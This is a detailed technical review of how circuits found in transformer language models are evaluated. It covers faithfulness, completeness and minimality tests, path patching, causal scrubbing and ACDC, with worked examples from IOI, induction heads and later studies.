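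Wang and colleagues treat 1% of the original logit difference as a nontrivial effect. For head 9.0, the effect is a change of 0.04 in the logit difference, which changes the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 4% and appears only after 12 other heads are removed. The paper does not report the same scores for heads outside the circuit, so it is hard to know whether an irrelevant head would also reach 1% with a suitable choice of $K$. The test gives good support for including most of the heads, but very little for 9.0 and 11.9, which both score 1%.

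The appendix also conflicts with the faithfulness result. It lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, but the reported gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. The preprint does not explain the discrepancy. The two experiments may have used different samples, a different number of ABC prompts in the averages, or different versions of the circuit. At 2.62, the circuit would recover 74% of the model's performance instead of 87%. The minimality scores depend less on the starting value because each is a difference between two measurements.

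The appendix also allows a rough check of completeness. Without its three name movers, the circuit has a logit difference of 2.11, compared with about 3.4 for the model without the same heads. The incompleteness score for that class would therefore be about 1.3. If the circuit started at 3.10 and fell by the same amount, the score would still be about 0.8, almost twice the faithfulness gap. Either figure is difficult to reconcile with the description of every whole-class score as small.

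### Removing the whole circuit

Instead of searching over $K$, many later studies run a single experiment: they remove the circuit from the model and test what remains. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* because nobody can calculate the original score for every $K$, and random sets approximate it unreliably. They argue that if the circuit is complete, the rest of the model should do no better than chance.

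This complement test is the case $K = C$ of the original definition, in which the circuit has no heads left:

$$|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$$

For the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the first term at about −0.12 and the second at about −1.19. The score is therefore about 1.07, or 30% of the original logit difference. The rest of the model gives the wrong name a higher logit, rather than scoring the two names about equally.

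Yu and colleagues also introduced a search method, DiscoGP, which trains switches on a model's weights and edges. The training rewards a circuit that reproduces the model's answers, a remainder that can only guess, and a small size. On IOI prompts, where guessing between the two names gives 50%, they measured these accuracies in GPT-2 small:

| Search method | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit |
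|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 100% | 49.2% |

ACDC's circuit passes the complement test even though it cannot do the task. Any circuit that includes a component the model can't work without would also pass, even if it were only GPT-2 small's first MLP. The complement test is therefore informative only alongside a faithfulness test. Even together, the two tests cover only the empty set and the whole circuit, so they could miss every mixed set that the greedy search found.

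Yu and colleagues take the ACDC result as evidence that the published IOI circuit is unfaithful. The evidence is indirect, because they tested ACDC's circuit rather than the 26 heads and set the removed connections to zero. They prefer zeros because other replacements stay very similar to the original values. The average similarity on IOI prompts was 0.943 for means and 0.996 for values from matched prompts, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But much of this similarity could come from grammar and constant offsets, which the IOI researchers wanted to preserve. A small difference between two vectors can still contain all the information about which name is repeated.

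The replacement values can also make the complement test impossible to pass. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. When they replaced every component they were testing with values from corrupted inputs, the addition sign was still among the model's top three predictions 99% of the time, so removing a circuit for addition could hardly reduce that figure. For the sine function, replacing the components with their means reduced the figure to 0%, and so did removing a circuit of 57 components. Before using the complement test, a researcher should therefore check what happens when all the components are removed.

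*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns similar requirements into formal statistical hypotheses. "Mechanism preservation" requires the circuit to perform as well as the model, "mechanism localization" requires that the model be unable to do the task once the circuit is removed, and "minimality" requires that the circuit have no redundant edges. The paper reports that a circuit for induction passes two of these three idealized tests and that a circuit for Python documentation passes the minimality test. Formal tests define a pass clearly, but a circuit can fail them and still be a useful approximation, so the paper adds more flexible tests that measure how closely a circuit meets the ideal. The preservation and localization tests still cover only the intact circuit and its complete removal, so they provide little evidence about partial removals.

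### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why searches that remove one component at a time tend to miss backups. An AND gate needs both inputs, as with two heads in series, while an OR gate needs only one, as with a name mover and its backup. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* adds a third type, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately to a total.

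Suppose that both inputs to a gate are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising changes one input from 1 to 0 in the original run, and denoising changes one from 0 to 1 in the corrupted run:

| Gate | Original output | After noising one input | Corrupted output | After denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

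Noising reveals the inputs of the AND gate but not those of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both reveal the inputs of the ADDER. The IOI study relied mainly on noising, which is why it found the backups only after knocking out the name movers.

Gates also show how the choice of test affects which components a circuit must include. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* gives this example:

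$$B_1 = A_1 \text{ AND } A_2, \qquad B_2 = A_3 \text{ OR } A_4, \qquad C = B_1 + B_2$$

With every input at 1, the output is 2. The smallest faithful circuit leaves out either $A_3$ or $A_4$, because the output stays at 2 without one of them. The smallest circuit that passes the complement test contains $A_3$, $A_4$ and either $A_1$ or $A_2$, because removing those three inputs is enough to bring the output to 0. Of the three tests, only the original completeness test requires all four inputs by itself, because it compares the circuit with the model both before and after removals.

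OR gates also make some searches unstable. ACDC removes whichever of $A_3$ and $A_4$ it reaches first and keeps the other. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients can miss both.

The paper's remedy is to run noising and denoising together. The method assigns an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER if both do. The two searches need to return similar numbers of edges. If noising returns many more, for example, the method will misclassify some ADDER edges as AND edges.

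On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the AND, OR and ADDER labels mostly predicted the effect of removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one edge into an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one edge into an OR gate did little. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates received edges almost entirely from heads of the same class in the published circuit, whereas AND gates usually combined different classes. This fits the idea that heads within a class can substitute for one another.

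The combined search also gave more consistent circuits. The researchers ran each method with 30 random seeds. With ACDC, 1,000-edge circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by about 22 more edges, on average, than those found by the combined search. With a method that trains a mask over the edges, the gap was about 90 edges. Removing the combined circuits did more damage to the model than removing noising circuits of the same size. But the combined circuits were no more faithful, and the researchers acknowledge that their contribution is largely theoretical.

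The analysis assumes that the component receiving a gate's inputs connects directly to the output. Nested gates can hide components from both methods. Take

$$B = (A_1 \text{ AND } A_2) \text{ OR } A_3$$

Noising $A_1$ has no effect because $A_3$ still works, and denoising $A_1$ has no effect because $A_2$ is still corrupted. The same is true of $A_2$. A chain of heads with a backup for the whole chain would behave like this, and finding it would require changing several heads at once.

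### Stronger and weaker kinds of minimality

Later work has often simplified minimality too. Van Breda and Acar remove each component of the circuit on its own and require performance to drop below a set level. This is quick, but it skips the step of first removing a set $K$ of other components, which can reveal the effect of a backup. In the two-chain model, a circuit with both chains would fail because removing any single component would not hurt performance. Pruning the circuit until it passed would leave only one chain, which the original completeness test rejects.

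Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality. They use a toy model with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, and both $v_2$ and $v_3$ output $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The model combines all six outputs with $\oplus$, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the result is $x_2$.

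| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

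Removing one component at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it isn't. In the locally minimal circuit, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which gives the right answer.

If faithfulness is the only requirement, the published IOI circuit has more heads than it needs. The 13-head circuit uses a subset of those heads and comes closer to the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the other heads to make the circuit more complete. Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit studies typically do not claim to have found the smallest set of components.

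A greedy search that removes unneeded components one by one is certain to reach a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The test is not monotonic for the IOI circuits. If passing meant coming within 0.2 of the model's logit difference, the 13-head circuit would pass with a gap of 0.1, but the 26-head circuit that contains it would fail with a gap of 0.46. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they selected heads by how well they passed both a removal test and a recovery test. Adding a head sometimes lowered the combined score, so their mathematical guarantee for greedy search did not apply to that score.

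Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity with a much stricter faithfulness test. They use verification software to prove, rather than check on sample inputs, that the circuit stays within a fixed distance of the model for every input in a continuous range. They also require this bound to hold for every replacement value the removed components could produce over a range at least as wide. Under a further condition on how those values combine, any circuit that passes will still pass when more components are added.

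They also use monotonicity to look for the smallest circuit. They identify "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal breaks every faithful circuit. In the two-chain model, one component from each chain forms a blocking set. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding it can take a very long time in the worst case, so they often approximate it.

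In a network that classifies handwritten digits, circuits found by testing sample images contained 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of them stayed close to the model throughout a small range around the images. Circuits proven to stay close throughout that range contained 15.8 neurons on average, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

These proofs cover more inputs and replacement values than any sample could, but they do not establish completeness in the original sense. The smallest faithful circuit in the two-chain model would still contain only one chain. Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision models, and current verification software cannot handle the largest networks. Applying the method to IOI would also require a suitable range of inputs, because a sentence cannot change gradually from "John" to "Tom" the way an image can change by a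 tiny amount in any pixel.

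## Testing a claim about many paths at once

Wang and colleagues tested their finished circuit by knocking out whole heads, so they never tested the complete chains of links that their explanation describes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test for such explanations. The researcher lists the paths from input to output that supposedly carry a behaviour, then feeds the original prompt through those paths and a different prompt through all the others. If the list is right, the output should not change.

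A path in this sense runs from a token to the output. One path in the IOI circuit starts at the first "John", goes through head 2.2 into the key of head 5.5, then into the value of head 8.6 and the query of head 9.9, and ends at the logits. The original procedure measures one of these links at a time.

A list of paths can be more specific than a list of heads or edges. Suppose heads $a$ and $b$ both feed head $c$, which feeds heads $d$ and $e$. A circuit that contains these four edges also contains all four routes through $c$. If a researcher thinks that $d$ uses only the information from $a$, and $e$ only the information from $b$, a list of paths can include only $a \to c \to d$ and $b \to c \to e$.

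Later publications do not always use the term "path patching" this way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for path patching but defines it as replacing what passes along a single edge.

### Giving each path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream:

$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$$

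The output of $f_0$ reaches the final sum both directly and through $f_1$. Suppose a researcher thinks that $f_1$ does not use this output. Changing the output of $f_0$ everywhere would not test that claim, because it would also change what $f_0$ adds directly to the final sum.

The solution is to copy every shared part of the network until each copy has only one destination. The final sum and $f_1$ each get their own copy of $A$, and each copy of $A$ gets its own $f_0$ and its own inputs. Written out in full, the network now has four inputs:

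$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each input starts exactly one path. The path from $x_3$ goes through both layers, the path from $x_2$ only through $f_1$, and the path from $x_1$ only through $f_0$, while the path from $x_0$ skips both. If all four inputs equal $x$, the result is the original output $G(x)$. To test the claim about $f_1$, the researcher changes only $x_3$.

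Ordinary activation patching is a special case of patching many paths at once. Noising a component gives the other prompt to every path through it, while denoising gives the original prompt only to those paths. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that denoising measures the path-specific effect with every route around the component blocked.

To test a claim that several paths are unimportant, the experimenter gives them all the same replacement prompt. Suppose one path adds $x$ to the output and another adds $-x$, because a layer has learned to erase $x$. If the replacement prompt changes $x$ from 5 to 2 on both paths, their sum stays at 0. Changing $x$ on only one path would move the sum to 3 or −3, and using separate prompts that set it to 2 on one path and 4 on the other would move the sum to 2 or −2. No single prompt produces these sums. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want to count the two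 paths as unimportant if they cancel throughout the dataset. Sharing the prompt also saves computation, because the software calculates each repeated term only once.

### Average unexplained effect

A testable claim specifies the computational graph, the important paths, a measure $\delta$ of the difference between two outputs, and a distribution of prompt pairs, each with a reference prompt $x_r$ and a counterfactual prompt $x_c$. The choice of pairs affects the score, so *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition between circuit-finding methods, describes data in which every prompt has a fixed counterfactual.

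Let $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ be the output when important paths receive $x_r$ and all others receive $x_c$. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is the average error that this causes, and the average total effect (ATE) is the average change when every path receives $x_c$:

$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right], \qquad \text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\right]$$

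$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}$$

As a small example, let $f_0$ return its input unchanged, let $f_1$ square its input, and let $\delta$ be the absolute difference. The network then computes $G(x) = 4x^2 + 2x$. The claim is that the path through both layers is unimportant, so $G_H = (x_c + x_r)^2 + 2x_r$.

| $x_r$ | $x_c$ | $G(x_r)$ | $G_H$ | Unexplained effect | $G(x_c)$ | Total effect |
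|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| Average | | | | 5 | | 10 |

The claim explains 1 − 5/10, or 50%. A claim that every path matters always scores 100%, and a claim whose errors exceed the total effect scores below zero. Because $\delta$ applies to each pair before averaging, errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

A poor claim can still get a high score. If $\delta$ is based on loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability, a confident model can have an enormous loss on the wrong prompt. The ATE is then so large that almost any claim scores near 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the loss from guessing uniformly could be a better reference point.

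### Refining the account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the simple account of induction in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. In this account, a previous token head marks the token that followed some token A, and an induction head uses the mark to copy that token when A recurs. Head 0.0 seemed to be the previous token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 the induction heads.

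The experiment measured the absolute change in loss at every token in the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web documents. Its baseline was narrower than the full ATE because only the two induction heads received other text. This changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, and a claim scored 0% if testing it changed the loss by the same amount.

| Claim | Information that the induction heads may use | Proportion explained |
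|---|---|---|
| Initial | Query and value from their own tokens directly, key from head 0.0 | 28.2% |
| Positional | The relevant tokens also through any head in layer 0 | 48.6% |
| Long | Three recent tokens for the query and three for the key | 55.2% |
| Final | For the key of head 1.5, also the token at the key's own position | 73.5% |

The initial claim left an average error of about 0.50, and the final one about 0.19. Testing the three parts of the initial claim separately gave 64.1% for the value, 48.7% for the query and 53.3% for the key. The whole claim scored lower than any part because testing it replaced more of the model's information at once.

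The first refinement came from attention patterns, which showed that several heads in layer 0 attend substantially to the current token. These heads therefore write a transformed copy of the token into the residual stream, and the induction heads could have learned to read this copy in addition to the original embedding. Adding these routes raised the score to 86.2% for the value and 72.6% for the query.

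The key reached only 55.8%, which suggested that tokens further back also mattered. Some layer 0 heads attend to several recent tokens, so the model could be matching "A1 A2 B … A1 A2" instead of a single repeated token. Allowing three tokens, the shortest window that worked well, for both the query and the key added 6.6 points to the overall score.

To find out what the claim still missed, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept one original text fixed, varied the replacement text, and recorded whether the loss rose or fell at each token. When they replaced the paths into head 1.5 that the claim left out, the model tended to do worse on words that had already appeared, such as "Newport". They proposed that this head also does "parroting", in which it attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur and makes the model more likely to predict them again, whatever came before them.

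Parroting requires the key to identify the token at its own position, which the simple account does not allow. Adding the necessary paths raised the score by 18.3 points. A comparison of two groups of tokens also supports the idea. Based on the reported errors, the unrefined claim explained about 76% of the effect where induction was likely to help, but only 46% for uncommon tokens that had appeared earlier. The same calculation gives 44% for the full dataset, not 55.2%, perhaps because it covers only head 1.5.

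The simple account therefore describes a real mechanism but leaves out most of what these heads do. Even the final claim leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained. A head like 1.5 could pass the random-token test that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit's induction heads and still do something else on ordinary text.

### Which heads use a number

In another experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small and the larger GPT-2 XL prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The models usually continue with a somewhat larger number and favour round ones. To find the heads that use N, the researchers took each head in turn, treated all paths through it as unimportant, and measured how much the predictions changed, using KL divergence. For path patching, they ran these paths on a prompt with another number, and for comparison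 they used the original prompt with Gaussian noise added.

Path patching implicated fewer heads than noise did, and results for heads 5.6 and 6.1 of GPT-2 small suggest why. The model normally assigns 88.1% probability to continuing with a number, and the table shows that probability after each change.

| Heads changed | With noise | With another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
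| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

These heads may help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can destroy that information, but substituting a different number preserves it. Path patching therefore excludes heads that only indicate that the token is a number and keeps those that depend on which number it is. The exclusion is not quite complete for head 5.6. Among numerical continuations alone, replacing its number caused a divergence of 0.008, slightly more than the 0.006 from noise.

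Noise may also make extra heads seem involved by putting the network into unfamiliar states. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism, so they cannot be certain which result is closer to it.

They also built a claim automatically by adding heads in order of their effect. In GPT-2 small, the score was 72.8% for a claim that only the paths through heads 9.1 and 8.8 mattered, and 98.0% for a claim with eight heads.

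### Comparison with causal scrubbing

The many-path test checks where information flows, but not what it represents. Chan and colleagues had introduced a stricter test in 2022, in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher writes the explanation as a second, human-readable graph and matches its nodes to parts of the model. The method then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

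In one example, part A of a model is hypothesized to check whether the first number in the input is greater than 3 and to ignore the other two numbers. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so A's outputs on them should be interchangeable. The two numbers that A ignores can come from any input. The procedure repeats such swaps at every step from the output back to the input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this changes every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit.

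In the IOI study, replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs on the "Mary, John, John" sentence with their outputs on "Alice, Bob, Bob" lowered the logit difference by nearly a third. If the heads carried only the position signal, the swap would not have lowered it. A test of paths alone could confirm that these heads matter, but it could not reveal that they carry more than the position signal.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that doesn't involve specifying what a node represents. It takes less computation because it needs only two prompts at a time. By contrast, Redwood Research's test of its most detailed claim about a small model that checks whether brackets balance combined up to 51 inputs. That claim scored 72%, while two less specific versions scored 88% and 84%.

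Redwood Research also applied causal scrubbing to induction, apparently in the same two-layer model. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the simple account explained 35%, and that four refinements explained 62%, 76%, 91% and 86%. The last score fell because the claim became more specific, requiring three layer 0 heads to work as if they attended only to the current token. The researchers accepted the slightly lower score in exchange for that specificity. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from path patching because they measure the net change in average loss, where increases and decreases can cancel, and only at tokens where induction is often useful.

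Variengien used causal scrubbing to test the IOI circuit. He gave the circuit's paths the correct prompt and gave all other paths one with the same template but different names. He left the MLPs active on every path because the original study made no claim about them. Because it used only two kinds of input, his test was close to the one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later formalised. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of both the IOI and causal scrubbing work, described the team's causal scrubbing results for IOI as "mediocre" and said that causal scrubbing helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability.

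It is also unclear how high a score should be. In a comment under Redwood Research's post, a member of the team regretted assuming that they knew how to interpret scores such as 20% or 50%. The commenter proposed judging an explanation by how useful it is for another task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

### Limits of the test

A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical components. If there are five, any three determine the result, so a claim that includes only three leaves no effect unexplained, even though the other two are equally part of the mechanism. The same could happen with name movers and their backups, so the test cannot replace the IOI study's completeness criterion.

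*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) addresses this problem by patching many randomly chosen sets of components while holding others fixed. Patching a set that contains both a head and its backup reveals their joint effect. If the backup is outside the set, it is held fixed and can't compensate for the head. But testing each candidate requires many such sets, with a separate run of the model for each set, so the method scales poorly to large models.

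The result also applies only to the dataset tested. Paths that have no effect there, or whose effects cancel out, may matter on other data. Even within the dataset, a limited sample can miss rare inputs on which the explanation fails. Proving a claim would require testing every possible input.

The number of paths is another obstacle because it grows exponentially with depth. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 choices per layer and $26^{12}$ paths, or about 95 quadrillion, and separating queries, keys, values and token positions would give even more. Miller and colleagues call tests at this level "often intractable" and leave them out of their experiments. Researchers can reduce the work by making claims about groups, such as all paths through one head, and by reusing calculations for paths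 that share a prompt.

The method in *Observable Propagation* (2023) searches for important paths without listing them all. It finds the $k$ most important connections to the output, extends each one backwards by one step in the $k$ best ways, and keeps the best $k$ of the resulting $k^2$ paths. It repeats the extension and selection until the paths are long enough. With $k = 10$ and the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, each step takes at most about 1,560 measurements. Like the backward search in the IOI study, this method can miss an important path if its last connection looks weak on its own.

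## Applying path patching to new tasks and larger models

Later researchers kept the idea of tracing a behaviour back from the output, but few repeated the IOI procedure unchanged. Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. The IOI study patched paths, as did two later studies, one on comparing years and one on recalling which sport an athlete plays. ACDC patched single edges, and the other three patched nodes.

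Seven well-known studies cannot show how common path patching is. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) counted publications on mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications for 2024, but they warn that such databases leave out the blogs and forums where much of the work appears.

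Three applications show how much of the procedure can change:

| | Greater-than | Entity tracking | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-2 small | Llama-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| Comparison prompts | Start year ends in 01 | Random objects, labels and question | One sentence, label or question changed |
| Measure | Probability of valid years minus the rest | Probability in the search, accuracy in the tests | Difference in log-probability |
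| MLPs | Nodes of the circuit | Left running | Late ones kept |
| What the faithfulness test replaces | All paths outside the circuit | Heads outside the circuit | Heads outside the circuit, at the last position only |

### Comparing two years

In the year-completion task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, any ending above 32 is valid after "from the year 1732 to the year 17". If $Y$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of ending $y$, their measure was

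$$\sum_{y > Y} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le Y} p_y$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. The comparison prompts were the same except that the start year ended in 01. If the original start year ends in 32, a component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, many of which are wrong, so patching it noticeably worsens the model's performance.

The search began at the logits, where head 9.1 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects. To find what acts through the layer 10 MLP, the researchers patched two routes together, one from that MLP straight to the logits and one through the layer 11 MLP first. The change could travel only through parts of the circuit already found, whereas the IOI procedure lets every component after the receiver respond. The result therefore excludes any effect the receiver has through circuit components not yet found.

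The main circuit has four MLPs and seven heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also appear in the IOI circuit, as induction heads. The seven heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position, and the MLPs raise the scores of later years. Patching also separated the MLPs' roles. Replacing only the direct contribution of the layer 8 MLP lowered performance by 14%, while replacing its contribution through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For the layer 10 MLP, the drops were 56% and 16%.

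The same method worked on single neurons. Most of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP had almost no direct effect on the task. No neuron can compute "greater than" alone, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of scores. But the ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the right pattern.

To test faithfulness, the researchers gave the real prompt only to the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt to all the others. The measure was 72.7%, about 89% of its original value. When they did the reverse, it was −36.6%. This method tests the circuit's connections, which the IOI study's head-by-head test did not.

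The circuit also accounted for some mistakes. When prompted with a war that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still favoured later years, using the same circuit. On a list of years in ascending order, the original circuit recovered only 67.8% of performance, but adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

The paper ends with advice for choosing a new task. The model should be able to answer with its next token, the right and wrong answers should be clear, and the measure should change gradually. The corrupted prompt should differ from the original in one or two tokens and have a different answer, as with "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". ABC prompts are unusual by this standard because they have no correct answer.

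### Keeping track of objects

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) applied path patching to Llama-7B. Each prompt placed seven objects in labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ended with a question such as "Box F contains the". The comparison prompts had random objects, labels and questions.

For each path, they divided the change in the correct object's probability by its original value, and kept the paths with the most negative results. Working backwards, they found four groups of heads:

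| Group | Position | Heads before pruning | Heads after pruning | What the group affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetcher | Last token | 50 | 40 | The logits |
| Position transmitter | Last token | 10 | 7 | Value fetchers' queries |
| Position detector | Box label in the question | 25 | 20 | Position transmitters' values |
| Structure reader | Earlier mention of that label | 5 | 5 | Position detectors' values |

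The arrangement resembles the IOI circuit. The value fetchers copy the answer, as name movers do, and the position transmitters direct them to it, as S-inhibition heads do. Further patching experiments indicated that the middle two groups mainly carry the position of the correct object, not its name or the label of its box.

Path patching ranked the heads but gave no natural cutoff, so Prakash and colleagues began with 90 and used minimality to prune them. For each head, they first removed up to 30% of the others in its group, chosen greedily. Removing a whole group, as the IOI study often did, would have done too much damage for any single head to repair. They dropped any head that then added less than 1% to accuracy, which left 72. Four heads appear in more than one group, so the 72 entries cover 67 of the model's 1,024 heads.

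The circuit and the full model both answered 66% of questions correctly, a faithfulness score of 1.0. Random circuits of the same size scored zero, so guessing did not inflate the result. But the circuit and the model may have been right on different questions. The method also kept only heads that help, so it could not find an equivalent of the negative name movers.

The circuit did less well on completeness. Without the value fetchers, the full model still answered 19% of questions correctly, while the circuit answered none correctly. Without the position transmitters, the figures were 23% and 2%. Llama-7B therefore has other ways to do the task. Prakash and colleagues suggest backup heads as one explanation.

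They then ran the same 72-entry circuit in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, where it kept 88% to 97% of each model's accuracy. They also ran a separate search in Goat-7B, a version trained on arithmetic, and found a larger circuit of 175 entries. In the original Llama-7B, this larger circuit scored 77%, better than the full model's 66%. They suspect this is because the circuit left out heads that work against the right answer.

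### Learning from examples in the prompt

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn to label sentences from a few examples. A prompt might follow each complaint with "bar" and each pleasant remark with "foo", then end with an unlabelled sentence. In the three models they examined, "writer" heads store the class of each example sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads oppose the most recent label, much as negative name movers oppose the name they attend to.

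Gao and Gao used a variant of the IOI method to trace connections. They inserted the outputs of 20 readers from a prompt with one example changed, then held chosen later components at their original inputs and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Path patching lets a change through a chosen route, whereas this method blocks the route. In Qwen3-4B, with rare words as labels, changing the example lowered the score by 1.80, and the 20 readers carried 1.08 of that. Holding the late attention heads reduced the readers' effect to 0.81, and holding the late MLPs as well reduced it to 0.39. About a quarter of the readers' effect therefore went through late heads, two fifths through late MLPs, and the rest directly to the output.

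To test faithfulness, they kept a set of heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with values from another prompt that used the same pair of labels. Their score is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference. Their reported changes imply these scores:

| Heads kept | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Rare words as labels |
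|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60% of the original score, but the table gives 49% for the first kind of label and 59% for the second. They later added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". The resulting 189 heads scored more than twice as high as the intact model, because the heads left out had, on balance, lowered the score.

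They present the higher score as a sign that the circuit is complete in the layers that matter. The IOI study defines faithfulness as the size of the gap in either direction, and by that definition the larger circuit is worse. Its gaps are 0.89 and 1.26, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the smaller one. The 189 heads are enough to produce the answer, but on their own they do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

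The test is also easier than the original because it replaces heads only at the last position. The model runs normally at the example labels, so the test covers how the model reads the stored information but not how that information is stored. For minimality, Gao and Gao measured heads one at a time and found none that lowered Qwen3-4B's score by more than 0.14. They did not run the IOI study's version, which removes other heads first.

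The choice of replacement values made a large difference here too. When they used averages from ordinary text, the named heads scored no better than a random set of heads or none. Even with matched prompts, mixing different pairs of labels could move the result by up to 1 in either direction. They report making this mistake in the first version of their test.

### The number of pairs

GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each gives 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504. Counting the later head's query, key and value inputs separately triples this to 28,512.

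A researcher can reuse the two runs that store the original and new activations, but each combination of sender and receiver needs two more. Testing every combination would take 57,024 runs per pair of prompts, or about 11.4 million for 200 pairs. Searching backwards avoids most of these runs, because each chosen set of receivers has at most 144 heads to test. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* used this approach, and its path patching experiments took no more than an hour on one Nvidia A100 processor, although its neuron experiments could take several hours.

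The number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of heads. Llama-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 507,904 pairs, or about 1.5 million if the query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Each run also takes longer than in a smaller model.

### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC automates the backward search. It treats heads, MLPs, the embedding and the output as nodes, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges if one node stands for the whole embedding. It works backward from the output, one node at a time, and replaces the value of each edge entering the node with the value from a corrupted prompt. It keeps the replacement if the output changes by less than a threshold, and otherwise restores the edge.

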